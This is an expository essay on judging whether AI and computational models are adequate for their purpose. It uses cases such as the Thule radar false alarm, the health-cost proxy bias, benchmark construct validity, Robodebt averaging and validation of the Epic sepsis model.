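# How to judge whether an AI system's model fits the part of the world it represents

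## What it means for a model to be adequate

An artificial intelligence (AI) system computes its outputs from a model, a set of mathematical relations that represents some part of the world, called the model's target. People write some models by hand, as when a pharmacologist writes a formula for how fast a patient absorbs a drug. Computers fit other models to data by adjusting thousands or billions of numbers until the outputs match recorded examples. Every model leaves out most of its target, so anyone deciding whether to rely on one must work out which omissions matter. Earth scientists, engineers and philosophers have argued for decades over how to do this. Many of them now judge a model by whether it is good enough for a stated use, a property they call adequacy for purpose.

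### Program, model and world

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, signalled that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. David Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the warning carried a certainty of 99.9 percent. The radar was detecting its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which nobody had considered when designing the system. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, credits common sense with preventing a counter-attack. The people who met hurriedly to assess the threat knew that the system was new, that relations with Moscow were not especially tense and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Wright notes that other accounts describe something closer to panic. Scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

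Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, was speaking to a congress of physicians against nuclear war. At the time, some military planners wanted computers to make launch decisions within seconds, and researchers in program verification were learning to prove mathematically that programs were correct. Smith asked whether such a proof would have prevented the Thule alarm. He thought it would not, for a reason that applies to much more than missiles.

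Smith observed that designers first form a model of a problem and then write a program in the model's terms. For a machine that administers drugs, they might make the absorption rate proportional to the patient's weight, to body surface area, or to some more complex function of weight, age and sex, but they would ignore the patient's taste in music. The designers of some traffic lights assume that every vehicle contains enough metal to trip a detector under the road and can clear the junction in a certain time. Bicycles often contain too little metal, and Smith once saw a tractor get only halfway across before the other road's light turned green. A model has to leave things out to be workable, but the system built on it still acts on real patients and traffic, including the details the model omits.

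Smith therefore separated the relation between the program and the model from the relation between the model and the world. A proof of correctness concerns only the first. The programmer writes a specification of what the program should achieve, then shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy it. The program and the specification both use the terms of the same model. Smith preferred to call the result "relative consistency", since it establishes only that two formal descriptions agree.

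His small example is a program that factors a number C. The specification requires two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer proves that the program meets it, enters 14, and gets back 1 and 14. The proof is sound, but the specification doesn't exclude the trivial answer. If the programmer adds that neither factor may equal 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. An outsider can immediately see what is missing from this specification. With the Thule radar, whoever wrote the specification would have had to think of the moon, and a designer who had thought of it would not have needed the proof to find the fault.

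Smith extended the argument to simulation. Engineers who cannot try a system in its real setting often test it in a simulation, which they also build from a model. A simulator that included the moon would have exposed the error at Thule, but its author would have had to know to include it. Smith concluded that neither proof nor simulation can replace experience in the real setting, with room for failures.

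The computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied that Smith had claimed too much. He distinguished two things that people call models. A tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that shares some properties with the real aircraft. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl is describing the bowl itself. Smith's conclusion about all computer systems holds only if they all depend on models of the first kind, and Ladkin denied that they do. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers is about mathematics, so people can establish rigorously that its requirements are correct.

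Ladkin also rejected Smith's remark that every abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject. The statement that a jacket is red is true even though it leaves out the jacket's size and pockets. He took another argument from Bishop Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. If designers could reach the world only through a stand-in, they could never tell whether the stand-in resembled it. If they can tell, they have some direct access to the world, and in at least some cases they could use that to write the specification without the stand-in.

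These objections defeat the universal version of Smith's thesis, but they do not vindicate the warning system, and Ladkin did not say that they did. He accepted that a proof does not in general guarantee that a program does what its users intend, and he called requirements "the logical weak point". Engineers can write a specification that allows for broken hardware by requiring that either the hardware has failed or the system behaves as described. Ladkin knew of no similar method for handling mistaken requirements. He listed drug dispensers and missile warnings among the cases where it may stay uncertain whether the system does what was intended.

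The red jacket example also applies less widely than it first appears to. A statement about the jacket's colour is still true if it leaves out the pockets. But a warning system infers "missiles" from "large echo over the horizon", and that inference is safe only if nothing else produces such an echo. An omission from a rule for action can therefore amount to a false assumption. Later work on computer simulation made much the same distinction as Smith. *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* (Babuška and Oden, 2006) argues that people can check the code and the numerical solution with a high degree of confidence, and that the main bottleneck is validating the mathematical model.

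### Models learned from data

Smith's examples of the drug dose and the traffic light rely on models that people wrote down. Many AI systems now use learned models. Learning does not necessarily close the gap between model and world, even though the data come from the world.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes how such a model is trained. The developer chooses a general form of function, f, with adjustable numbers called parameters, and collects training data, pairs of an input x and the desired output y. For a program that recognises cats, x might be a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, written as a list of 784 numbers, and y the label "cat" or "not a cat". An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to bring f(x) closer to y across the training pairs. In a deep neural network, f has many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by some of the parameters,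 adds others, and applies a simple nonlinear step to the result, such as replacing every negative number with zero.

A function with enough parameters can memorise its training pairs, so developers hold out some examples as test data and measure the function's error on them after training. A low error is evidence that the function has learned regularities that extend beyond the pairs it was fitted to.

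A pharmacologist who writes a dosing formula decides that absorption depends on weight and specifies how. The developer of a learned model leaves the form of the relation to the fitting procedure, which may find one that no pharmacologist would have guessed. People still decide a good deal, and one of Freeborn's demonstrations makes these decisions explicit. He wrote a formula for a landscape with a central peak and a crater, and trained a network of roughly 700 parameters to reproduce it. He chose the inputs (three coordinates), the region from which he drew the 262,144 training points (a cube from −3.5 to 3.5 in each direction) and the measure of error. The network's surface is a patchwork of flat pieces that approximates the smooth original. Freeborn could compare the two because he had written the original formula, but nobody has such a formula for traffic or disease.

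The measure of error that he used, mean squared error, is among the most common:

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between a model's outputs and the recorded answers. Suppose two models recommend drug doses for a hundred patients. One is wrong by 1 milligram for every patient, while the other is exact for ninety-nine patients and wrong by 10 milligrams for the last. Both have a mean squared error of 1, so a training algorithm that minimizes this measure would rank them equally, even though a doctor might be unconcerned by the first model's errors and alarmed by the second's. Whoever chooses the measure therefore decides which mistakes count as equal, even if they don't realize it.

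The choice of data matters in the same way. If the engineers at Thule had trained a classifier on a month of radar recordings in which the moon happened not to cross the beam, any test set held out from those recordings would have contained no moonrise either. The classifier could have scored perfectly on the test and still raised the alarm on October 5. If they had recorded only the strength and direction of each echo, those variables might not have been enough to distinguish the moon from a missile, however long they recorded.

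A held-out test has one advantage over Smith's simulations, because its examples come from the target. A good result is therefore some evidence about the relation between model and world, but only for the recorded variables and the sampled conditions. Mathematical proofs about AI systems have a related limit, because someone must first state the property to prove.

### Why no test verifies a model

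Earth scientists had faced this difficulty with models of rock and water. By the early 1990s they were using simulations to argue that projects such as the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe, and many described their models as "verified" or "validated". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) objected to both words in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*.

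Strictly, verifying a model means demonstrating that it is true. This is possible only in a closed system, such as a proof in symbolic logic, where people have established every component independently and know it to be correct. A groundwater model is not closed in this sense, because it requires values for the porosity and conductivity of rock across a whole region, and hydrologists measure these at scattered points, usually on a far smaller scale than the blocks into which the model divides the ground. Closely spaced drilling could itself alter the rock, and hydrologists would have to mine out the region to know the values perfectly. The measurements also rest on assumptions.

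A successful prediction does not prove that a model is true. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate the point with a promise: "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." A visitor who finds the author at home revising cannot conclude that it is raining, since the author may have stayed in on a fine day. Similarly, the observations a model implies may occur even if the model is false. Another model may imply them equally well, or two mistakes inside the model may cancel out. A failed prediction is more informative, though it may be unclear which part of the model caused the failure.

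Oreskes and colleagues criticized a common way of testing models in hydrology. Some hydrologists divided their data in two, tuned the model on one half and compared its results with the other half. They called the comparison "verification". It usually went badly, and they tuned the model again until it fitted. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that the supposed verification was merely more tuning, and said that such a model had "forced empirical adequacy". The same happens in machine learning when developers keep revising a model in light of its score on held-out data. The test examples have then shaped the model, so the score no longer shows how well it will do on new ones.

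A good fit to past data also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. The article cites a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of groundwater models with later events. None of the five models had predicted accurately. Typically, the modellers had misconceived the system or conditions had changed unexpectedly, and in several cases they had tuned the model on too short a record. The sample is small and includes only aquifer models, but the logical argument is more general. The authors supposed that it held for "many biological, economic, and artificial intelligence models".

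On this account, people can confirm a model, which means supporting it to some degree. Support grows with the number and variety of successful predictions. Not everyone accepted the conclusion. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found authors who thought validation essential and others who thought it impossible. They disagreed partly about what "validation" means. Specialists in simulation often call a model valid for a particular application, whereas Oreskes and colleagues mainly objected to the claim that a validated model shows how the world really is.

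### Adequacy for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker shares their worry about overconfidence but thinks that even "confirming the model" misdescribes what a test can do. Modellers usually know from the start that their model is false in places, because they put the simplifications there themselves, so it makes little sense to gather evidence that it is true. Users who hear that tests have confirmed a model may also trust all of its outputs, including ones the tests did not cover. Parker instead proposes testing the claim that the model is adequate for some purpose. Evidence for or against that claim can come from how the model was built, how well its components perform, and direct or indirect tests of the whole model.

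Parker defines adequacy in two ways. In the weaker sense, a model is adequate for a purpose in a single instance if using it achieves the purpose. If a climate scientist uses a model to find out whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950 and reaches the correct answer, the model was adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often mislead her about other questions. In the stronger sense, a model is adequate for a purpose in a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. Parker's example is a model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it to predict whether the water at certain places will pass a dangerous level within 48 hours. They follow a set procedure, in a climate like today's and with their computers running normally. The model is adequate for that purpose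 in that context if using it this way would very likely give them the right answer.

Someone deciding whether to deploy a system generally needs the stronger kind of adequacy, because one success may be luck. The definition sets no threshold for "very likely", and the right threshold presumably differs between a film recommendation and a missile warning.

On either definition, adequacy is a relation among the model, its target, the user, the method of use, the circumstances and the goal. Thule shows why the model and its target are not enough. If the method of use includes the conference of people who knew where Khrushchev was, the radar's model contributed to a correct decision that day. If the same model had detected the same moon while connected to an automatic launcher, it would have contributed to a catastrophe.

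Representational accuracy, by contrast, is how closely a model matches its target, regardless of what anyone wants to use the model for. A model can have either property without the other. A weather model that always forecasts temperatures two degrees too high is wrong every day, but it may serve forecasters very well if they know about the error and subtract two degrees. A storm-surge model that reproduces the movement of the water almost perfectly but takes four days to run is useless for a warning that must go out within two days, though it might help an engineer designing a sea wall.

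Oreskes and colleagues warn that errors can cancel each other out and make a faulty model seem correct. For Parker, such errors need not count against a model, provided that they keep cancelling throughout the context of use. An evaluator therefore has to find out why the model succeeds, because a cancellation that depends on present conditions may end when those conditions change.

One objection to this view is that it faults models for problems that lie elsewhere. An excellent model counts as "inadequate" if its user is confused or its input data are poor. Parker answers that the judgment applies only to that context of use and doesn't imply that the model is what should be changed. Getting better data or training the user may be easier. She also agrees that accurate models are desirable for many scientific purposes.

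A harder problem is who sets the purpose. One group working on nuclear waste had proposed that a model need only be adequate for a given purpose, which in their case was showing compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues objected that this left open whether the regulations were adequate. Parker's definitions start from a given goal, so they do not settle that question. Wright points out that the radar at Thule correctly detected something big coming over the horizon. If its designers had stated the goal as detecting large objects there, the events of October 5 would have counted as a success.

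## Stating what the model must get right and what its variables measure

Nobody can test the statement "the model is accurate", because it doesn't specify what the model should get right, how closely or how often. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) proposes testing a model's adequacy instead. To do that, evaluators first have to write down what the model must achieve, and then find out whether the quantities in that requirement are the ones that matter.

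People often describe a model's purpose ambiguously. They may, for instance, confuse an organisation's aim with the model's part in it. Parker discusses work by Haasnoot and colleagues (2014) on the Rhine delta, where the ultimate aim was efficient flood protection and a supply of fresh water. The model only had to predict, in a coarse-grained way, how various policies would affect the water, so that planners could screen and rank them. A good model could do that even if the planners then chose a bad policy.

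### Writing the claim

One of Parker's examples is a model that predicts the power output of a set of wind turbines to a stated accuracy. An invented version shows how much a testable claim has to contain. Suppose a grid operator wants to use a learned model to forecast the output of a 300-megawatt wind farm, so that it can arrange backup power for the following day. The claim might read:

> This claim covers days when the duty engineers in the control room run the model at 10 a.m. on the national weather service's latest forecast, at least 90 of the farm's 100 turbines are working, and no storm warning is in force. On at least 95 percent of those days, the model's prediction for every hour of the next day will be within 30 megawatts of the metered output.

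The target is the farm's output, and the goal is to predict it for each hour of the next day. The users are the duty engineers, and their method is to run the model at a set time on a particular weather forecast. The circumstances are that the turbines are working and there is no storm warning. The required reliability is that predictions stay within the tolerated error of 30 megawatts on 95 percent of days.

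Parker gives examples of models that fail because of their users or their method. One has very accurate equations that are too complex for its users to find the explanation they need, and another has a simplification that amplifies common errors in its starting data. If the engineers at the wind farm switch to a cheaper weather forecast, their earlier tests no longer directly support the claim, even though the model is unchanged. Limiting the claim to times with "no storm warning in force" makes it easier to satisfy, so the limit is reasonable only if the engineers have something else to rely on when a storm is coming.

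The size of the tolerated error should depend on the decision that the forecast informs. If the operator keeps 30 megawatts in reserve, it can absorb a shortfall of 25 but not one of 50. A surplus may matter less, because the engineers can turn turbines down, so the claim could allow a larger error in that direction. A required reliability of 95 percent permits about 18 bad days a year, and the claim would still be true if they all fell in the coldest weeks, when people use the most electricity. An operator worried about that could write a separate claim for winter and base its required reliability on how serious a failure would be.

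Once the operator has chosen a figure, such as 95 percent of days, an evaluator can work out how many days to test. If the model met the limit on exactly 95 percent of days, its chance of passing on n randomly chosen days in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent at n = 59. Fifty-nine random days without a failure are fairly strong evidence that the model is at least that reliable. If the model fails once, the evaluator needs 93 days for equally strong evidence. Ten days without a failure would show little, because a model that fails one day in ten has about a one-in-three chance of passing all of them. Neighbouring days tend to have similar weather, so the evaluator should spread the sample over the year.

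### Four kinds of evidence

An evaluator can gather two of Parker's four kinds of evidence, from the model's construction and from its components, before testing the model as a whole.

Knowing how a model is built can be enough to reject it. Some climate models have a "slab" ocean, which doesn't represent the ocean's internal movements. A scientist studying how those movements will change as greenhouse gases rise can rule out such a model without running it. A model's construction can also support a claim, though usually less decisively. If a species of mouse shares certain biochemical pathways with humans, a researcher has more reason to expect a drug trial in those mice to be informative about people. For the wind farm, the evaluator could check whether the model's inputs include wind speed at turbine height and whether its training data cover a whole winter.

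Evaluators can also test components separately. Engineers sometimes specify in advance how close one component's results must be to the observed values, for example within 5 percent. In the Rhine study, the evaluators simulated past years and checked whether the model's water-distribution component correctly showed when a key set of lakes had crossed the levels at which significant damage begins. Such results need interpreting, because errors in different components can cancel. Suppose the wind farm's weather forecast always overstates the wind, and the learned model has learned to compensate during training. The forecast would do poorly on a component test, but replacing it with a more accurate one could make the power predictions worse.

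In a direct test, the evaluator examines a sample of the uses that the claim describes. For the wind farm, the evaluator compares the 10 a.m. predictions with the meter readings. Parker says that how strongly the test supports the claim depends on the size of the sample and on whether it is random or contains unusually easy or difficult cases. Fifty-nine calm June days would be a poor test of a claim about the whole year.

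Many claims can't be tested directly. Directly testing a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor would require a breach, but scientists can test the model indirectly by checking how well it simulates the spread of other materials in other places. They then have to judge how much the differences matter. If the test sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success at the test sites may only weakly support using the model for the reactor. The Rhine evaluators, who were modelling conditions up to the end of the century, changed the dikes in their model and asked experts and stakeholders whether the resulting fall in flood damage was plausible. That test can reveal absurd behaviour, but not a mistake in the model that the experts also make.

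Most evaluations combine several of these kinds of evidence, and Parker points out that evaluators rarely explain how. Haasnoot and colleagues concluded that their model was adequate after answering yes to a series of questions about its design and performance, but they did not say why those answers together were enough.

### Models with no single purpose

A general-purpose language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can be used for many tasks, from drafting letters to summarising medical records. If adequacy depends on a purpose and a context of use, nobody can judge whether the model is adequate until someone specifies both. A hospital could do so by claiming that, when nurses on a certain ward use the model to summarise discharge notes written in English, at least 499 summaries in 500 will list every current medication. The same model might meet this standard for notes in English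 but not for notes in Polish.

People can evaluate a model in this way even when it has thousands of uses, because Parker does not ask for a formal evaluation of each one. She thinks careful assessment is desirable where people can foresee serious harm from wrongly accepting a model, which is more likely with medication lists than with birthday poems.

Joel Katzav, a critic of the purpose-based view, argued that scientists often cannot tell whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term changes to within a specified margin of error, and proposed asking only whether the models' results are real possibilities. Parker replies that this only replaces one purpose with an easier one, and she recommends doing so in general. A law firm that cannot show that a language model gives correct legal advice may still be able to show that it finds nearly all the relevant clauses in a contract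 for a lawyer to read.

The developer of a language model has a harder task than the hospital or the law firm because it does not know most of the model's uses in advance. Developers therefore report scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and present the scores as measures of broad abilities such as reasoning. Parker's view allows for this, since evaluators may first study a model's accuracy in various respects so that they can better judge it for particular purposes later. But the hospital would do better to test the summaries, because inferring the claim about medications from a reasoning score requires assuming that the benchmark measures reasoning and that reasoning is what its summaries require.

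### When one group makes the data and another uses it

The developer doesn't know what the hospital will use the language model for, and the hospital knows little about how the developer built it. The philosopher Jacqueline Wallis has raised a similar difficulty about data. Bokulich and Parker (2021) hold, in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, that data represent the world and that people should evaluate them, like models, by their adequacy for particular purposes. Wallis (2026) replies, in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, that this may not be a good standard when the people who generate data are separate from those who use it. She argues from a case in microbiome research, the study of communities of microbes, and limits her claim to "data models", a term that she thinks covers three different things.

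Microbiome researchers use software to infer from fragments of DNA which microbes are in a sample. Different programs do this in different ways, and no one has established a single correct way. A group of social scientists tried to document the assumptions in the programs now in use, and published a catalogue, *Metagenomics tools employed in microbiome research, 2018-2023, per peer-reviewed publications* (2024). They could not finish the task because published papers describe those assumptions inconsistently and incompletely. A biologist who reuses a table of species from such a paper may therefore be unable to find out what counted as detecting a species. The laboratory that produced the table could not have known what the biologist would want to ask.

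Wallis's argument does not automatically extend to the models AI systems use to compute their outputs, but much of the data used to train those models has a similar history. Hospital staff enter diagnoses and charges to bill insurers. Years later, a developer may train a model on those entries to predict who will become ill. The staff had no reason to consider whether their entries were adequate for that purpose, and the developer may not know which conditions the staff tended to leave out.

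This difficulty is often smaller for a system in use, because its user has a goal and can compare the model's outputs with what happens. The grid operator can check predictions against the meter without knowing the history of the training data, because the meter records the quantity the operator cares about. A hospital that tested its illness model against the same billing records would be relying on the people whose separate purposes caused the problem, so the model could pass and still perform badly. Wallis's objection is therefore strongest where the record of outcomes comes from someone with a different purpose. Even there, the hospital still wants adequacy, but there may be nobody who can judge it unless the people who make the data write down how they made it.

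### Constructs and proxies

Many AI systems deal with quantities that can't be measured directly, such as a patient's need for care or a teacher's effectiveness. Social scientists call these constructs. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains that measuring a construct requires inferring it from things people can observe, and that this inference always rests on assumptions. For instance, a researcher may use income as a proxy, or substitute, for socioeconomic status. Construct validity is the extent to which such measurements capture the construct.

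Jacobs and Wallach start with height, which seems to need no inference at all. They write the nth measurement of a person's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. People who state their height on dating websites make errors that do not average out. Both men and women exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more. A developer who trained a model on these heights could collect millions of them without removing the error. A held-out test would not reveal it either, because the test examples would contain the same exaggerations.

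An evaluator can check whether a measurement is reliable, meaning that similar inputs give similar outputs, before asking whether it is valid. Many American school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in pupils' test results as a proxy for how effective a teacher is. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores must have reflected something else.

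Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The examples below come from their article.

| Aspect | Question for the evaluator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | A jump from 6 to 96 in a year does not. |
| Content validity | Do they cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Arrests include false arrests and leave out crimes that lead to no arrest. |
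| Convergent validity | Do they agree with measures that people have already validated? | A value-added model gave a low score to a teacher whom her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all praised. |
| Discriminant validity | Do they track some other construct? | If a measure of socioeconomic status correlated perfectly with gender, it would be suspect. |
| Predictive validity | Do they predict related things that went into neither the measure nor its formula? | People with a higher measured height should tend to weigh more. |
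| Hypothesis validity | Do they support what researchers already have reason to believe about the construct? | Income mostly reproduces the link between status and health, but wealthy students with low incomes are an exception. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the measurements? | Teachers who know that test results determine their scores teach to the test. |

If two measures share a flaw, their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate. American courts use a system named COMPAS to score the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other systems that rely on arrests, but that would not show that any of them measures crime.

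Some constructs also have several defensible meanings. Doctors dispute the definition of sepsis, for example, which complicates the evaluation of any model that predicts it. Journalists concluded that COMPAS was unfair because it wrongly gave high-risk scores to Black defendants more often than to white defendants. Northpointe replied that it was fair because Black and white defendants with high-risk scores reoffended at the same rate. Researchers later proved that no such system can satisfy both standards when the two groups' rates of reoffending differ. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as a disagreement about what fairness is, which further measurements can't settle. An evaluator can still proceed if someone states which meaning the measurements should capture.

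### Cost in place of need

The best-known study of a bad proxy in an AI system concerns American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health problems, and they use commercial software to choose the patients. SCAN Health Plan's *dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides about the study, gives a figure of 70 million patients a year for the product the researchers examined. The software predicts the future cost of each patient's care. Programme managers assume that the patients in greatest need will benefit most, and the developers assumed that these patients will also cost the most.

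*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used medical records from a large academic hospital to compare the health of roughly 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients whom the software had scored. Judging by signs of uncontrolled illness, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Because access to care was unequal, hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so a model that predicted spending rated Black patients as less needy.

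An ordinary test of the predictions would not have revealed the fault, because the software predicted costs accurately. The researchers found it only when they compared the scores with health, which the developers had not built the model to predict. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, this comparison was a test of predictive validity. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

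The researchers then changed the label, the quantity that a model learns to predict. Using the same patients' data, they trained one model to predict total cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Among the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients made up 14.1 percent under the cost model and 26.7 percent under the chronic conditions model. Working with the software's manufacturer, the researchers also tested a label that combined health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 percent. The patients and the kind of model had stayed the same, so most of the bias must have come from the choice of label.

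A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. It includes only diagnosed conditions, and patients with poor access to care may have others that no doctor has found. The sickest patients may also not be the ones a programme can help most. But the new label was much closer to the programmes' stated basis for selection. The original model would have suited an insurer that wanted only to forecast its spending, since cost is the right quantity for that purpose.

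### What language-model benchmarks measure

Reasoning and harmlessness are constructs too, and a developer who reports a benchmark score is using a proxy for them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 mostly recent language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the articles defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts whose meaning researchers dispute. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 53 percent of the articles gave at least some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, so these percentages are less certain than they look.

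Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that school pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so if a researcher reuses the questions to test a language model, a good score will not predict how the model handles larger numbers. They also consider GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems, generally valid for its stated purpose, but answering its questions requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Models also do significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because some of the originals had appeared in their training data.

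In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks to test whether the benchmarks measure what their authors say they do. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and calculated, for every pair, how closely the two rankings of the models agreed. If the benchmarks measure what their authors intended, those for the same concept should rank the models similarly, and those for different concepts should agree less.

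Benchmarks for the same safety concept tended to agree only weakly. For abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same one. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

They also analysed individual questions. For a pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gives each language model a single level of ability across both, and another that gives it a separate ability for each. They then compared how well the two statistical models predicted answers that had been held back. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a statistical model scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. If separate abilities predict no better than a single one, the two benchmarks may be measuring the same thing.

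BBQ is a set of questions about social groups that researchers use to measure bias. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, so Desai and colleagues suggest that BBQ accuracy may measure reasoning. They add that it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. If it does measure reasoning, a buyer may learn very little about bias from such a report.

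Two benchmarks can rank models alike while measuring different abilities, because larger and newer models tend to be better at most things, just as pupils who do well in French often do well in physics. Weak correlations are ambiguous too, since the same word may mean different things in two safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues say that a poor result in their question-level analysis is a reason to look more closely at a benchmark but does not by itself prove it invalid. For the hospital with the discharge notes, such a result is one more reason to check a sample of summaries.

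### Robodebt

Systems that don't use machine learning can also depend on a bad proxy. Jacobs and Wallach describe an error that Human Rights Watch found in Universal Credit, a British welfare payment. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages they received during a one-month period that began when they submitted their claim. Someone who received £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would then get less benefit than they were due. The developers could have found the fault by moving the start of the period and checking whether the measured income changed.

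Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake over a longer period. From 2015 the government compared the income benefit claimants had reported with annual figures from the tax office. The law tied a person's benefit to their income in each fortnight, which the annual figures did not show. Where the two sources differed and the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the system divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit, and the government demanded repayment of the difference.

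Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights of the year and nothing in the other 13. Their annual income is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $200. While out of work, the person correctly received $500 a fortnight, or $6,500 in total. If they had earned the average of $1,000 in each of those fortnights, they would have been entitled to only $100 a fortnight, or $1,300. A system that used the average would therefore bill them $5,200 when they owed nothing.

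The averaged figures are 1,000 dollars too high in 13 fortnights and 1,000 dollars too low in the others, so the average error is zero and the annual total is correct. But the errors do not cancel when the debt is calculated, because the person claimed benefits only in the fortnights when the figure was too high. For someone with the same pay all year, averaging would have given the correct answer. But people often claim benefits because they have lost a job or have irregular work, so the scheme applied the formula to many of the people for whom it was least suitable.

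In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that calculating debts by averaging might not be consistent with the law. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that such a debt was not valid. By then it had wrongly claimed more than 1.7 billion dollars from some 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021.

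The formula was open and easy to understand. It divided annual income by 26, and a programmer could have proved that the software did this correctly. To see that it was inadequate, someone also had to know how claimants' incomes varied during the year and that the law assessed each fortnight separately. The department could reasonably have used the same annual figures for another purpose, such as choosing whose records an official should examine, provided that the official then obtained the payslips. To calculate debts from them, it needed evidence that the averaged income was nearly always close to what people had earned in the fortnights when they claimed. It could have tested that on a few hundred claimants whose payslips it already held.

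## Testing predictions in the setting of use

Researchers have repeatedly tested the Epic Sepsis Model directly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, an American medical records software company, released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. A hospital deciding whether to switch on the alerts also needs to know how often they are correct and whether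 they arrive before staff would have acted anyway.

### Cases, outcome and threshold

The test cases should be the patients the hospital will use the model on, usually everyone who arrives during a continuous period. Adding easy cases raises the score. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 of the model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts and found an AUROC of 0.89. About two-thirds of those patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. A hospital that mainly wants help with its inpatients should pay more attention to the lower figure.

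Leaving out hard cases also raises the score. Version 2 is unreliable during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. At the threshold the researchers used, the model caught 60 percent of the remaining cases, or 42 percent of all sepsis cases there.

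The evaluator must also decide what counts as sepsis and when it began. Epic trained the first version on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used a different definition when they tested that version on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan. They counted patients who met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or who had a diagnosis code plus specified signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of each other. Under this definition, they found an AUROC of 0.63.

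Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are an imprecise record of who was ill. Epic had also trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, but clinicians miss some cases. Both AUROC figures could therefore be correct, but a hospital looking for cases that its doctors might miss would learn little from Epic's figure.

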